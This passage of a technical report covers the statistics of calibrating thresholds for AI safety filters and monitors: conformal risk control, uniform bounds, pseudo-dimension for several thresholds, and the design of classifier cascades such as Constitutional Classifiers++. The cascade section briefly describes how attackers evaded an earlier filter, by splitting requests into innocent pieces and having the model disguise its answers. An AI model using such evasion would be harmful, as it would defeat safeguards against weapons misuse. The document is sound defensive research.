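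The naive rule picks the lowest t whose measured rate is at most 0.1%, which allows ten flags. The true rate at that threshold averages 0.11% and exceeds the target 58% of the time. For one sample in 20, it is above 0.17%, or 1,700 false alarms a day.

With more examples, the flag rate the operator can allow gets closer to the rate they want. With 100,000 examples, they can allow 83 flags, and the true flag rate averages 0.084%. With a million, they can allow 947, and the true rate averages 0.095%.

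The 10,000 requests from 500 users in the previous section were equivalent to only about 1,500 independent requests. This guarantee needs at least 2,995 independent requests, so an operator with that sample couldn't give it, even though the raw count is more than three times the minimum.

### What the average guarantee saves and costs

Conformal risk control gives only the average guarantee. For false alarms, the rule that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced is to choose the lowest t for which

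n/(n + 1) · R̂(t) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The left side is the number of flags in calibration plus one, divided by n + 1. With 10,000 examples and a 0.1% target, the rule allows nine flags, compared with four for the high-probability guarantee and ten for the naive rule.

Even with no flags, the left side is 1/(n + 1), so n + 1 must be at least 1/α. The minimum is therefore 99 examples for a 1% target and 999 for 0.1%, about a third of what the high-probability guarantee requires when δ is 5%. With fewer examples, no t within the range of scores meets the condition, and the filter has to let everything through.

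The saving comes from allowing the true rate to exceed the 0.1% target in some samples. When the threshold flags nine of 10,000 examples, the true rate exceeds the target in 46% of samples. With the minimum of 999 examples, it exceeds the target in 37% of samples and exceeds 0.3% in 5% of samples. A company that calibrates hundreds of filters separately may not mind, because the high and low rates average out across its products.

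Both rules choose t from the same sorted list, so each threshold has both kinds of guarantee, with different numbers. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) shows how to convert one into the other. In the 10,000-exchange case, setting t at the tenth-highest score gives a rate that averages 0.1% and stays below 0.16% with 95% confidence. An operator can therefore use the rule that needs fewer examples and still report a high-probability limit, as long as they report the higher number.

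The average guarantee also requires a weaker assumption about the data, since exchangeability is enough. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains that the high-probability guarantee needs independent draws from one distribution. Without them, the fraction of the sample that scores below a threshold may not approach the fraction of traffic that does as n grows.

Conformal risk control also covers errors that vary in size. If the largest possible loss is B, the rule replaces 1/(n + 1) with B/(n + 1), so n + 1 must be at least B/α. For example, an operator who rates each miss from 0 to 10 for severity and caps the average severity at 0.05 would need at least 199 harmful examples. Raising the top rating from 10 to 100 to cover one catastrophic category would raise the minimum to 1,999, even if no example in the sample belonged to that category.

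### Bounds that hold at every threshold

An operator who wants to plot the measured false-alarm rate against t and trust the whole curve needs the uniform guarantee. The standard tool is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality of 1956, with the constant that Pascal Massart established in 1990:

P(|R̂(t) − R(t)| > ε for some t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). With δ at 5%, that is 738 examples for an ε of 5 percentage points, about 18,400 for 1 point, and about 1.84 million for 0.1 points. Each tenfold reduction in ε requires a hundred times as many examples.

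With 10,000 harmless examples, ε is still 1.36 points. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* adds ε to the rate the operator uses to set t, so the guaranteed rate cannot be lower than ε. Guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% this way would take 1.84 million examples, over 600 times the order-statistic minimum.

Using the same ε at every threshold wastes examples. A measured rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. This is largest when p is 50%, and about 16 times smaller when p is 0.1%. An additive bound has to be wide enough for the threshold that flags half of all harmless traffic, even though no operator would use that threshold.

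Relative-deviation bounds allow a smaller gap between the measured and true rates when the true rate is smaller. Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, prove one that covers all thresholds at once. With high probability, the gap is at most √(pΔ) at every threshold with a true rate p between Δ and 50%, where Δ is a small number that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Estimating p to within, say, half its value then takes a number of examples roughly proportional to 1/p, compared with 1/p² under an additive bound.

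Their theorem doesn't give a sample size because its constants are unspecified. The multiplicative Chernoff bound, a classical bound for one fixed threshold, shows roughly how much smaller the sample can be. Suppose the operator wants at most a 5% chance that a threshold with a true rate of 0.1% measures 0.05% or less. The Chernoff bound requires about 24,000 examples, while the additive inequality, with ε at 0.05 percentage points, requires 7.4 million. Under the exact binomial sum, 12,000 examples are enough, because the chance of six or fewer flags, a measured rate of 0.05% or less, is then below 5%.

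Bartl and Mendelson also prove matching lower bounds, so their result is the best possible up to constant factors. Even at a single fixed threshold, gaps of about √(pΔ) occur about as often as the theorem allows. They also show that covering every threshold at once requires an extra factor of log log n in Δ. This factor hardly matters in practice, since log log n is 2.2 for 10,000 examples and 2.6 for a million.

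The exact binomial rule is the better choice for a single threshold and a yes-or-no error. Uniform bounds become useful when an operator tunes several parameters together and has no sorted list of scores, as the next section describes.

### A phishing filter with a 1% cap

Bista and colleagues compared ordinary calibration with the conformal rule on phishing and spam. They collected 39,935 distinct emails from four public collections. They used 26,202 for training, 3,742 for validation, and 2,000 legitimate ones for calibration. They tested on the other 7,991, of which 3,911 were legitimate. About 71% of the unwanted emails were spam and the rest were phishing.

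Three models scored the emails. BERT, a small language model, was fine-tuned on the training emails. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o were prompted to give the probability that each email was phishing, without any training examples.

For each model, they set a threshold in four ways. Three used the validation emails. One of these was a raw threshold that kept the measured false-alarm rate to 1%, and the other two used standard methods that first adjust the scores to be better probabilities. Temperature scaling stretches or shrinks the model's confidence by a single fitted number, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function. The fourth way applied the conformal rule to the 2,000 calibration emails. At a 1% target, the rule allows 19 of them to be flagged, while the high-probability guarantee with δ at 5% would have allowed 12.

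| Model | Distinct scores | Raw threshold: false alarms | Raw threshold: caught | Conformal: false alarms | Conformal: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal rule kept all three models under 1%, while the raw threshold went over 1% for both prompted models. For those two models, temperature scaling and isotonic regression led to exactly the same decisions as the raw threshold. Both methods keep the scores in the same order, and with only ten or eleven values, the cutoff fell in the same place each time. With BERT, isotonic regression was slightly over, at 1.3%.

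The conformal rule finds cut-offs in advance, using only legitimate emails. An operator who had seen the test labels could have picked the same cut-offs by hand. The rule didn't make any model better at telling phishing from ordinary email.

Coarse scores limit how well any rule can work, because t can only move from one score value to the next. Claude's filter was identical at targets of 1% and 5%, and GPT-4o's was identical at 0.1% and 1%. At a 0.1% target, BERT caught 97% of unwanted emails but Claude caught only 4%. These figures have only the average guarantee, since 2,000 emails are too few for the high-probability guarantee at 0.1%.

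Bista and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4o. The first was to sample three answers with some randomness and average their scores, which raised the number of distinct scores to 105. The conformal filter then caught 73%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The raw threshold on the same averaged scores still overshot, with a false-alarm rate of 1.9%. The second remedy was to break ties at random, which raised the share caught to 80%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. But about 17% of decisions then depended on a random number, so the same email could pass one day and not the next. Averaging triples the number of answers needed to score each email, but decisions are repeatable once the scores are fixed, so it is easier to defend to a user.

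A monitor with very coarse scores may catch nothing. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that warns when an AI agent's task is heading for failure. With a 10% cap on false alarms, 25 of its 48 test runs raised no alarms. So many successful tasks had reached the monitor's highest risk level that t had to be set above that level to stay within the cap. Ties also caused a software error. The code raised t by the smallest possible step to keep tied scores from setting off alarms, but a lower-precision comparison rounded the step away, and false alarms rose in several runs.

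Bista and colleagues also tested BERT on a more realistic mix in which 2% of emails were unwanted. The conformal threshold cut false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, a reduction of 25 (95% confidence interval 10 to 43). Precision rose from 71% to 78%. The raw threshold had already met the 1% target, so the improvement came from a slightly stricter cut-off.

The catch rates may overstate how well the models work. A simple text classifier could identify which collection an email came from 97.7% of the time, so the models may have partly learned to recognise the collections. This doesn't affect the comparison between calibration methods, because all four used the same scores.

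Bista and colleagues also calibrated on one source of legitimate email and tested on another. When they calibrated BERT on emails from Enron, a former energy company, and tested it on the SpamAssassin collection, the false-alarm rate was 2.1%, twice the target. GPT-4o reached 1.7% when calibrated on SpamAssassin and tested on Enron, while Claude stayed below 1% both ways. A change of source can raise the false-alarm rate much more. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a filter for messages between AI agents, with thresholds set to flag none of 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On new kinds of request, the same thresholds flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies for one model and 69 of 192 for the other.

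## Tuning several parameters at once: pseudo-dimension and piecewise structure

Suppose a filter uses two scores, one from a probe and one from a judge model, and flags an exchange only if the probe's score exceeds t₁ and the judge's exceeds t₂. The exact rule for one threshold worked because lowering t flagged the harmless examples in a fixed order, from highest score to lowest. Two thresholds give no such order, since raising t₁ while lowering t₂ can change which exchanges the filter flags without changing how many. Many pairs of thresholds may flag exactly four of 10,000 harmless examples. If the operator picks the pair that catches the most attacks, the binomial sum no longer gives the risk of exceeding the target.

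Statistical learning theory deals with this by counting how many different results a family of filters can produce on the same examples. The fewer there are, the less likely a setting is to look good by luck. Nobody seems to have published an application of this theory to safety filter thresholds, so the figures for filters given here come from applying the general theorems directly. The nearest guarantee for a guardrail is in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which certifies the system prompt of a model that screens for threats such as prompt injection. One of its methods fixes a pool of candidate prompts before testing them on calibration data. A later section of this report covers tests of that kind.

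### Shattering and pseudo-dimension

Each of n examples is assigned a witness, which is a number to compare its loss with. The family of filters shatters the n examples if, for some fixed choice of witnesses, varying the parameters can produce all 2ⁿ combinations of which losses are below their witnesses and which are not. The pseudo-dimension, written Pdim, is the largest number of examples that the family can shatter. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, any witness between 0 and 1 will do, and the family shatters a set of examples if, for every subset, some setting of the parameters gets exactly that subset wrong. In this case the pseudo-dimension is the same as an older measure, the VC dimension.

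A filter with one threshold can't do this even for two examples. Suppose two harmless requests score 0.25 and 0.45. A threshold below 0.25 flags both, one from 0.25 to just under 0.45 flags only the higher-scoring request, and one of 0.45 or higher flags neither. No threshold flags the request at 0.25 without also flagging the one at 0.45, so only three of the four combinations occur. The same is true of any other pair of examples, so the pseudo-dimension is 1.

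The number of parameters is not always a good guide to the pseudo-dimension. A filter that flags an input with score s whenever sin(w·s) is positive has only one parameter, w, but it can shatter sets of any size because a large w makes the sine wave oscillate very fast. The example is artificial, but it shows why a bound on the pseudo-dimension has to account for how the loss varies with the parameters.

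If every loss lies between 0 and H, classical results link the pseudo-dimension to sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the average loss on the sample and the true average loss is at most

C · H · √((Pdim + ln(1/δ)) / n)

at every setting of the parameters at once, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the filter or the traffic. This is a uniform guarantee, so it holds however the operator chose the setting. Doubling the pseudo-dimension at most doubles the number of examples needed.

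The number of examples needed, n, grows with H², where H is the largest loss. Raising the top severity rating from 10 to 100 would therefore take 100 times as many examples for the same gap. Under the conformal rule, the minimum sample grew only in proportion to H.

A low pseudo-dimension doesn't help if the loss has no upper limit. *CASP* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves this for software that uses learned predictions to discard parts of hard optimization problems. The software checks each discard before acting on it, which limits how bad the result can be. A version without checks has a pseudo-dimension of the same order but no limit on its loss. For any sample size, the paper constructs a mixture of two problems on which, with probability at least 90%, the measured and true average losses differ by at least 1 at some setting. Such a mixture can combine an ordinary problem with one so rare that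 the sample probably doesn't include it, but with a loss so large that it still dominates the true average. An operator who scores a filter's misses by severity without setting a maximum would have the same difficulty.

### The dual function of one exchange

Calculating a pseudo-dimension directly is awkward because the loss takes text as its input, and texts don't lie on a line or a plane. Balcan and colleagues instead hold the example fixed and treat the loss as a function of the tuned parameters, which are numbers. This function is called the example's dual function.

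The harmless question about household cleaners had a score of 0.62. With one threshold, its dual function is a single step:

```
loss
  1   ─────────────────┐
                       │
  0                    └────────────
      0              0.62          1    threshold t
```

The filter wrongly flags the question when the threshold is below 0.62 and lets it through otherwise. For a harmful request, the loss instead steps up from 0 to 1 as the threshold increases. If we add the judge model and it gives the same question a score of 0.40, the loss is 1 in the rectangle of the (t₁, t₂) plane where t₁ is below 0.62 and t₂ is below 0.40, and 0 everywhere else.

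Most small changes to a threshold don't affect this function, but some flip it from 1 to 0. Methods that assume a smooth loss therefore don't work. However, the jumps are few and their positions are simple, which is enough to bound the number of examples needed.

### Counting cells

With one threshold t, the scores of the n examples cut the line into at most n + 1 intervals. Moving t within an interval changes no decisions and therefore no losses, so all n dual functions are constant on each interval. With d thresholds, each applied to its own score, the examples cut each axis into at most n + 1 intervals, which together divide the parameter space into at most (n + 1)^d boxes, or cells.

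All the settings in a cell give the same losses, so the family can produce at most (n + 1)^d combinations on the n examples. Shattering takes 2ⁿ combinations. If the family shatters n examples, then

2ⁿ ≤ (n + 1)^d.

With one threshold, this holds for n = 1 but not for n = 2, since 4 is more than 3. With two, it holds up to n = 5 (32 against 36) and fails at n = 6 (64 against 49). With three, it holds up to n = 10 (1,024 against 1,331) and fails at n = 11 (2,048 against 1,728). The pseudo-dimension is therefore at most 1 for one threshold, 5 for two and 10 for three. For ten thresholds, the limit is 59.

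*Learning to Screen* (2019) uses the same idea for selection policies with d thresholds. A threshold can split m items sorted by value in only m + 1 ways, and the paper concludes that the policies' VC dimension is O(d log d).

The count applies to any way of combining the comparisons. The filter might flag an exchange when both scores are high, when either one is, or when the second score is high and the first falls between two thresholds. The loss can also include the amount of computation used, since that too depends only on which comparisons are true.

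Because the count is this general, it includes combinations that a particular filter can't produce. A filter that flags only exchanges scoring above all d thresholds, for instance, can't shatter any set of d + 1 examples. For each of the d scores, we can pick the example with the lowest value. This picks at most d examples, so at least one remains. If the filter flags all the picked examples, each threshold must be below every example's value for that score, so the filter flags the remaining example too. Its pseudo-dimension is d. For two thresholds that is 2, compared with the limit of 5 from counting cells.

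### The general theorem

Balcan and colleagues prove a version of this argument for boundaries of almost any shape. They call a set of dual functions piecewise decomposable if, for every example, at most k boundaries of some fixed type divide the parameter space into regions, and a single function of some fixed type gives the loss in each region. For the two-threshold filter, the boundaries are the lines t₁ = 0.62 and t₂ = 0.40, k is 2, and the loss is constant in each region.

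Two numbers describe how complicated the boundaries and pieces are. Let V be the largest number of boundaries that can divide the parameter space into all 2^V combinations of sides. For cuts on a single line V is 1, since two cuts make three intervals, not four. Let P be the corresponding number for the pieces, which is small when the loss is constant in each region. (Formally, V and P are the VC dimension and pseudo-dimension of the "dual classes", in which parameter settings act as the functions and boundaries or pieces act as the inputs.) The theorem is that

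Pdim = O((P + V) ln(P + V) + V ln k).

The proof again counts cells. Together, the n examples have at most kn boundaries. By Sauer's lemma, a classical counting result, these boundaries create at most (ekn)^V regions, where e is about 2.718. Within a region, each example's loss follows one piece, and the pieces can produce at most (en)^P combinations of "at least" and "smaller". Shattering the n examples requires all 2ⁿ combinations, so 2ⁿ can be at most (ekn)^V · (en)^P. Solving for n gives the theorem.

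The bound on the pseudo-dimension depends on the number of boundaries only through its logarithm, so losses that jump many times can still be manageable. Suppose a monitor applies one threshold t to every step of an agent's task, and the loss is the share of steps that it gets wrong. As t rises, false alarms disappear and misses appear, so the loss can go up and down many times. With k steps per task, n tasks divide the line of possible thresholds into at most kn + 1 intervals. The pseudo-dimension is then at most 5 for tasks of 10 steps, 9 for 100 steps and 13 for 1,000 steps.

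The pseudo-dimension depends on how often the loss crosses a given level as t varies. Balcan and colleagues call these crossings oscillations. If every step in every task were harmless, the loss could only fall as t rose, so it would cross each witness at most once. The pseudo-dimension would then be 1, however long the tasks were.

They also give two examples to show that the theorem can't be much improved in general. One is a method for lining up DNA or protein sequences that has a single tuned parameter, so V is 1. Its pseudo-dimension still grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of boundaries, so the ln k in the theorem is necessary. The other is a voting mechanism with n voters, where V is n and there are only two boundaries per example. Its pseudo-dimension grows at least in proportion to n. These are worst cases, and a particular filter can have a much lower pseudo-dimension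 than the theorem allows.

The theorem holds wherever the jumps fall. Some other results, including those for updating a threshold during use, require dispersion, which means that the jumps are not concentrated in one place. Language models used as judges can easily violate this condition, because they use only a few score values and all the jumps fall on those values.

### Tuning weights as well as thresholds

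An operator might instead add the two scores with weights, flag an exchange when w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ exceeds t, and tune w₁, w₂ and t. The filter's decision on the cleaners question then changes where 0.62w₁ + 0.40w₂ = t. This equation defines a plane that divides the three-dimensional space of settings into two half-spaces, and the filter flags the question at every setting in one of them. For half-space boundaries, with a loss that is constant or linear in each region, Balcan and colleagues show that the pseudo-dimension is O(d ln(dk)), where d is the number of tuned parameters.

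The pseudo-dimension of this filter is exactly 3. All the planes pass through the origin, and n such planes divide space into at most n² − n + 2 regions. Three planes can make eight regions, just enough to shatter three examples, but four make at most 14, too few for the 16 combinations that four examples require. This agrees with the general result, cited in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020), that linear classifiers on k features have VC dimension k + 1. If neither weight can be negative, so that a higher score never helps an exchange pass, the pseudo-dimension drops to 2.

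Tuning the weights on the calibration sample takes more examples than these small numbers suggest. The exact rule for one threshold applies only to a frozen score, and changing w₁ or w₂ changes the score. The operator can tune the weights on one sample and set t on another with the exact rule, or tune w₁, w₂ and t on the same sample and rely on a uniform bound.

### How many examples that means

The general bound gives no sample size until someone puts a number on C. The classical inequality of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis has explicit constants. For losses of 0 or 1,

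P(the gap exceeds ε at some setting) ≤ 4 · m(2n) · exp(−nε²/8),

where m(2n) is the largest number of combinations of losses that the family can produce on 2n examples. By the cell count, m(2n) is at most (2n + 1)^d. Setting the right side to 5%, with ε at 5 percentage points, gives the middle column of this table.

| Thresholds | Examples, any values allowed | Examples, 256 preset values for each threshold |
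|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 51,000 | about 1,800 |
| 2 | about 92,000 | about 3,000 |
| 3 | about 134,000 | about 4,100 |

Two thresholds require far fewer than 92,000 examples. For one threshold, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the same guarantee with 738 examples, about a seventieth of the table's figure for one threshold. Much of the excess comes from the proof, which compares the sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. This step gives an exponent of −nε²/8, while the best bounds for a single setting have −2nε². With the stronger exponent, the same formula would give about 4,500 examples for two thresholds.

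The proof also treats every cell as a separate chance for the measured rate to be far from the true one. But neighbouring cells usually decide only one example differently, so their measured rates are too high or too low together. Like other additive bounds, the inequality has to allow for error rates near 50%.

The last column shows how much the requirement depends on what one counts. If the operator decides in advance that each threshold can take only 256 values, two thresholds have 65,536 possible settings. Applying a standard bound for averages to each setting and adding up the risks lowers the requirement to about 3,000 examples. (A later section covers searches over preset grids.) Coarse scores help in the same way, although they hurt the phishing filters. If two judges each use 11 known values, there are only 144 different pairs of thresholds, and about 1,700 examples are enough.

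*Approximation and generalization properties of the random projection classification method* (2021) studies a method that projects the data onto randomly chosen directions and sets a threshold on the result. The paper splits the possible classifiers into independent groups and gets a much tighter bound than the general one for a VC dimension of only 2, even when the number of projections is quite large.

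At low target rates, the additive bound is even less practical for two thresholds than for one. With an ε of 0.1 percentage points, it requires about 360 million examples. A relative-deviation bound again needs far fewer. If the chosen pair of thresholds flags none of about 117,000 harmless examples, the true false-alarm rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. That is still nearly 40 times the 2,995 examples a single threshold needs for the same guarantee.

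An operator who wants a number for a safety case should therefore get it from fresh data. They can tune both thresholds however they like on one sample, freeze them, and run the filter on 10,000 new harmless exchanges. As in the single-threshold case, four flags or fewer are enough for a 0.1% target, and the pseudo-dimension doesn't affect this limit. The drawback is that the new exchanges can't be used to choose the thresholds. If the filter fails, retuning it and testing it on the same exchanges would undermine the guarantee.

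The theory is more useful for comparing designs before collecting any data. It shows that the sample requirement grows roughly in proportion to the number of thresholds, even though the number of cells grows exponentially. A third threshold adds about 42,000 examples in the middle column and about 1,100 in the last one. The theory also shows which changes require few extra examples, such as adding steps to a task, and which require many, such as replacing a threshold with a large set of trained weights.

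The uniform bound also lets an operator tune every stage of a filter on the same sample. *Structured Prediction Cascades* (2012), an early analysis of classifiers arranged in stages, proves its bounds for one stage at a time. Combining them into a bound for the whole cascade requires a fresh sample for each stage. With a five-stage filter, an operator would have to divide an already scarce set of harmful examples into five parts.

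### A measurement of the gap

Li and Hai measured how the gap changes with the number of thresholds, using optimization problems instead of filters. Their thresholds decide which options the software may discard. The loss is the cost of the final solution divided by the lowest possible cost, so an optimal solution has a loss of 1. They prove, with an argument much like the cell count above, that the pseudo-dimension is O(p log K) for p thresholds and problems with at most K options.

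For the main test they used 52 problems in which a few options cost far more than the rest. They tuned 2, 4 or 8 thresholds on a small number of problems, then compared the average loss on those problems with the average loss on other problems. After tuning on five problems, the gap between the two averages was 0.0044 with two thresholds, 0.0088 with four and 0.0092 with eight. Tuning eight thresholds on 20 problems instead of five reduced the gap to 0.0010.

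Both changes are in the direction the theory predicts, but their sizes match less well. Under the square-root formula, going from four thresholds to eight should widen the gap by about 40%, but it widened by only 5%. Four times as many problems should halve the gap, but it fell to about a ninth. The formula is an upper bound, so the gap can fall faster than it predicts, and with 52 problems and gaps this small, chance could explain a lot of the difference.

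All the gaps were tiny compared with the best achievable average loss, 1.086. With only five problems to tune on, the theoretical bound would be too wide to rule anything out. On problems with ordinary costs, the gaps were about a tenth as large, and only the eight-threshold version stood out. With a single threshold on those problems, every value in the safe range had the same average loss.

### Parameters that act inside training

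Some parameters change the score itself, whereas a threshold only changes what the filter does with it. Regularization strength, for example, controls how hard training pushes a classifier's weights towards zero. Each value produces a different trained classifier, with different scores for every input.

Balcan, Nguyen and Sharma (2025) studied this problem for one such parameter, α, in *Sample complexity of data-driven tuning of model hyperparameters in neural networks*. In their setting, an "example" is a whole training dataset. The performance at α is the best that any weights w can achieve on that dataset, so the dual function contains an optimization problem.

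That can destroy a simple structure. In one of their examples, performance is the polynomial wα − w³/3. For a given α, the best non-negative w is √α, which gives a performance of (2/3)α^(3/2), and this isn't a polynomial in α. They handle this by bounding the number of jumps and local peaks that the dual function can have. This bounds its oscillations, and the earlier theorem then bounds the pseudo-dimension. The method works for only one tuned parameter, and when performance varies within each region, it needs some regularity conditions on the boundaries.

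In February 2026, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, extended the theory to several parameters. They write "the loss is at least z" as a logical statement about all possible weights. An algebraic procedure then removes the weights from the statement and leaves polynomial conditions on the tuned parameters alone. Suppose there are p tuned parameters and d trained weights, and the training loss consists of T polynomial pieces with M boundaries and degree at most Δ. Their bound on the pseudo-dimension is

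O(pd log(M + T + d) + p²d log Δ).

In August, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, improved it to

O(p log T + pd log(M + d) + pd log Δ).

The improvement comes from counting connected regions of the parameter space, which avoids much of the overcounting in the earlier proof. The new bound grows in proportion to p, while the old one had a p² term. Nguyen and Nguyen also construct problems whose pseudo-dimension is at least of order p log T, and others where it is at least of order pd log(1 + M/d). Le and colleagues had already found problems where it is at least of order pd log Δ. These examples leave little room to improve the August bound.

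Developers usually judge a regularization strength on separate validation data, which makes the bounds larger. The main term in the August paper is then of order pd², times a logarithm. A probe that reads 4,000 activations has about 4,000 weights (d), so with two tuned parameters (p), pd² is about 32 million. That is a number of training datasets, not labelled exchanges, and nobody has that many.

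Tuning requires far fewer examples when there is an explicit formula for the best weights, as in ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights. Le and colleagues show that the bound then depends on the logarithm of the formula's complexity, often with no separate dependence on the number of weights. *Algorithm Configuration for Structured Pfaffian Settings* (Balcan, Nguyen and Sharma, 2024) extends the general approach to losses and boundaries that involve exponentials and logarithms. Its results cover regularised logistic regression, a common way to build a probe.

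A company could use this theory if it trained hundreds of similar classifiers, perhaps one for each customer, and wanted a regularization strength that would work for the next one. An operator training a single filter has a sample of only one dataset, so the theory gives them no useful guarantee. They can instead train a few candidates at different strengths, freeze them, and compare them on separate calibration data. Choosing among a few frozen classifiers is a much easier statistical problem than choosing from a continuous range.

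Other methods bound the error of a single trained judge directly from the number of labelled examples. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) does this for fine-tuned safety models. Its bounds depend on the number of bits needed to describe the fine-tuning, divided by the number of examples. With compact fine-tuning methods, it gets informative bounds from as few as 792 examples. Standard LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding small matrices to it, gave no useful bound in any of the tests, even with about 300,000 examples. The LoRA descriptions in that case took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, or at least two bits per example. By comparison, describing two thresholds with 256 possible values each takes 16 bits in total.

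### The computing cost of finding the best setting

Even with enough examples, the best setting can be hard to find. For a few thresholds, the operator can test one setting in each cell. With 10,000 examples, two thresholds produce about 100 million cells, which is manageable, but three produce about a trillion, which calls for a more efficient search.

Parameters that act inside training can be much harder to tune, as Sharma (2026) shows in *Computational Complexity of Data-Driven Configuration for Integer Programming, Clustering, and Learning Algorithms*. One example is the lasso, a form of linear regression whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Even though there is only one number to tune, deciding whether any penalty strength in a given range achieves zero validation error is NP-complete, so no fast method exists for every case unless P = NP.

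The difficulty comes from the number of intervals on the line. As the penalty changes, weights become positive, negative or zero, and q features can produce (3^q + 1)/2 different patterns, or about 1.7 billion for 20 features. The construction that produces this many patterns relies on input values of wildly different sizes, which ordinary data may never have. Sharma also proves that the expected number of patterns grows only polynomially if random Gaussian noise affects the features.

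A filter with a few thresholds is closer to one of the paper's easy cases, in which the number of tuned parameters is fixed and the boundaries are flat. The number of cells then grows only polynomially with the sample size, and an exact search can run in polynomial time. An operator who searches only some of the cells may miss the best setting, but a uniform bound still applies to the setting they choose.

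## Setting the thresholds of a classifier cascade

Checking every exchange with a second large model can take nearly as much compute as running the chatbot, so some filters work in stages. In a two-stage cascade, a classifier that needs little compute scores every exchange. Those that score above a threshold t₁ go to a second classifier that needs more compute, and the filter refuses the ones that score above t₂ there. All other exchanges pass.

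### How the two stages' errors combine

Let f₁ and f₂ be the two classifiers' false-alarm rates, and m₁ and m₂ their miss rates, when each runs alone on all traffic. The cascade's false-alarm rate is at most the smaller of f₁ and f₂, and raising either threshold never increases it. A harmful exchange gets through if either classifier passes it, so the cascade's miss rate is at least the larger of m₁ and m₂ and at most m₁ + m₂.

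How much the classifiers' mistakes overlap determines where the rates fall within these limits. Suppose the first classifier flags 10% of harmless exchanges and misses 2% of harmful ones, while the second flags 0.1% and misses 10%.

| Overlap between the classifiers' mistakes | False alarms per million harmless exchanges | Misses per 1,000 harmful exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 |
| What independence would give | 100 | 118 |
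| Complete | 1,000 | 100 |

It is tempting to multiply 10% by 0.1% and expect 100 false alarms per million. That works only if the two classifiers' flags on harmless exchanges are independent, and they rarely are, because both classifiers read the same text. A nurse's question about overdoses is likely to get a high score from both. The correct formula is

false-alarm rate = f₁ × (share of escalated harmless exchanges that the second classifier flags).

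That share is 0.1% under independence but 1% under complete overlap, so multiplying the two rates can understate false alarms tenfold.

The miss rate is much less sensitive to overlap. In this example it is between 10% and 12%, and more overlap lowers it. The product m₁m₂, which is 0.2% here, is the chance that two independent classifiers both miss, so it would be the miss rate of a filter that refuses whenever either classifier flags, not of this cascade.

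### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic uses a cascade to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the filter. The oldest had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Attackers got past it by breaking a request into innocent-looking pieces or by having the model disguise its answer. The next version replaced both classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation, and the cascade was a way to reduce that.

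In the first cascade, the second stage is a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues set t₂ so that this classifier, running alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They set t₁ low enough for the first stage to flag "the vast majority" of examples from internal red-teaming, but gave no exact figure. These choices fit the error limits above. Because the cascade can't refuse more than its second stage would alone, t₂ limits false alarms whatever t₁ is. The operator can then lower t₁ to avoid misses, which adds computation but can't raise false alarms above that limit.

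About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The first-stage model uses about a third as much compute as the second, but it screens all traffic, so it accounts for about 77% of the total (0.33 of 0.43, where 1 is the compute needed to run the second stage on everything). The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The newer second-stage model alone used three times less, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of only about 1.8.

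The final version replaces the first-stage model with a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which costs almost nothing because the chatbot computes those activations anyway. If the probe's score exceeds t₁, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, and the filter compares t₂ with a weighted sum,

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The scores are logits, the values a model computes before converting them to probabilities. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran this version in a shadow deployment, which scored live traffic without acting on the result. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%.

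| Version | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries (95% interval) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 19 (10 to 32) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 9 (1 to 32) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 9 (3 to 21) | 0.036% |
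| Probe, then weighted sum | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 5 (0.1 to 28) | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The paper gives the counts and rates but not the intervals, which are calculated from the counts by assuming independent discoveries. The intervals overlap a great deal. If the oldest and newest versions were equally vulnerable, there would still be about a 15% chance of one discovery or none against the newest, given 14 discoveries in total. The counts are good evidence that the cascades did not become much weaker as they needed less compute, but they aren't enough to rank the last three versions.

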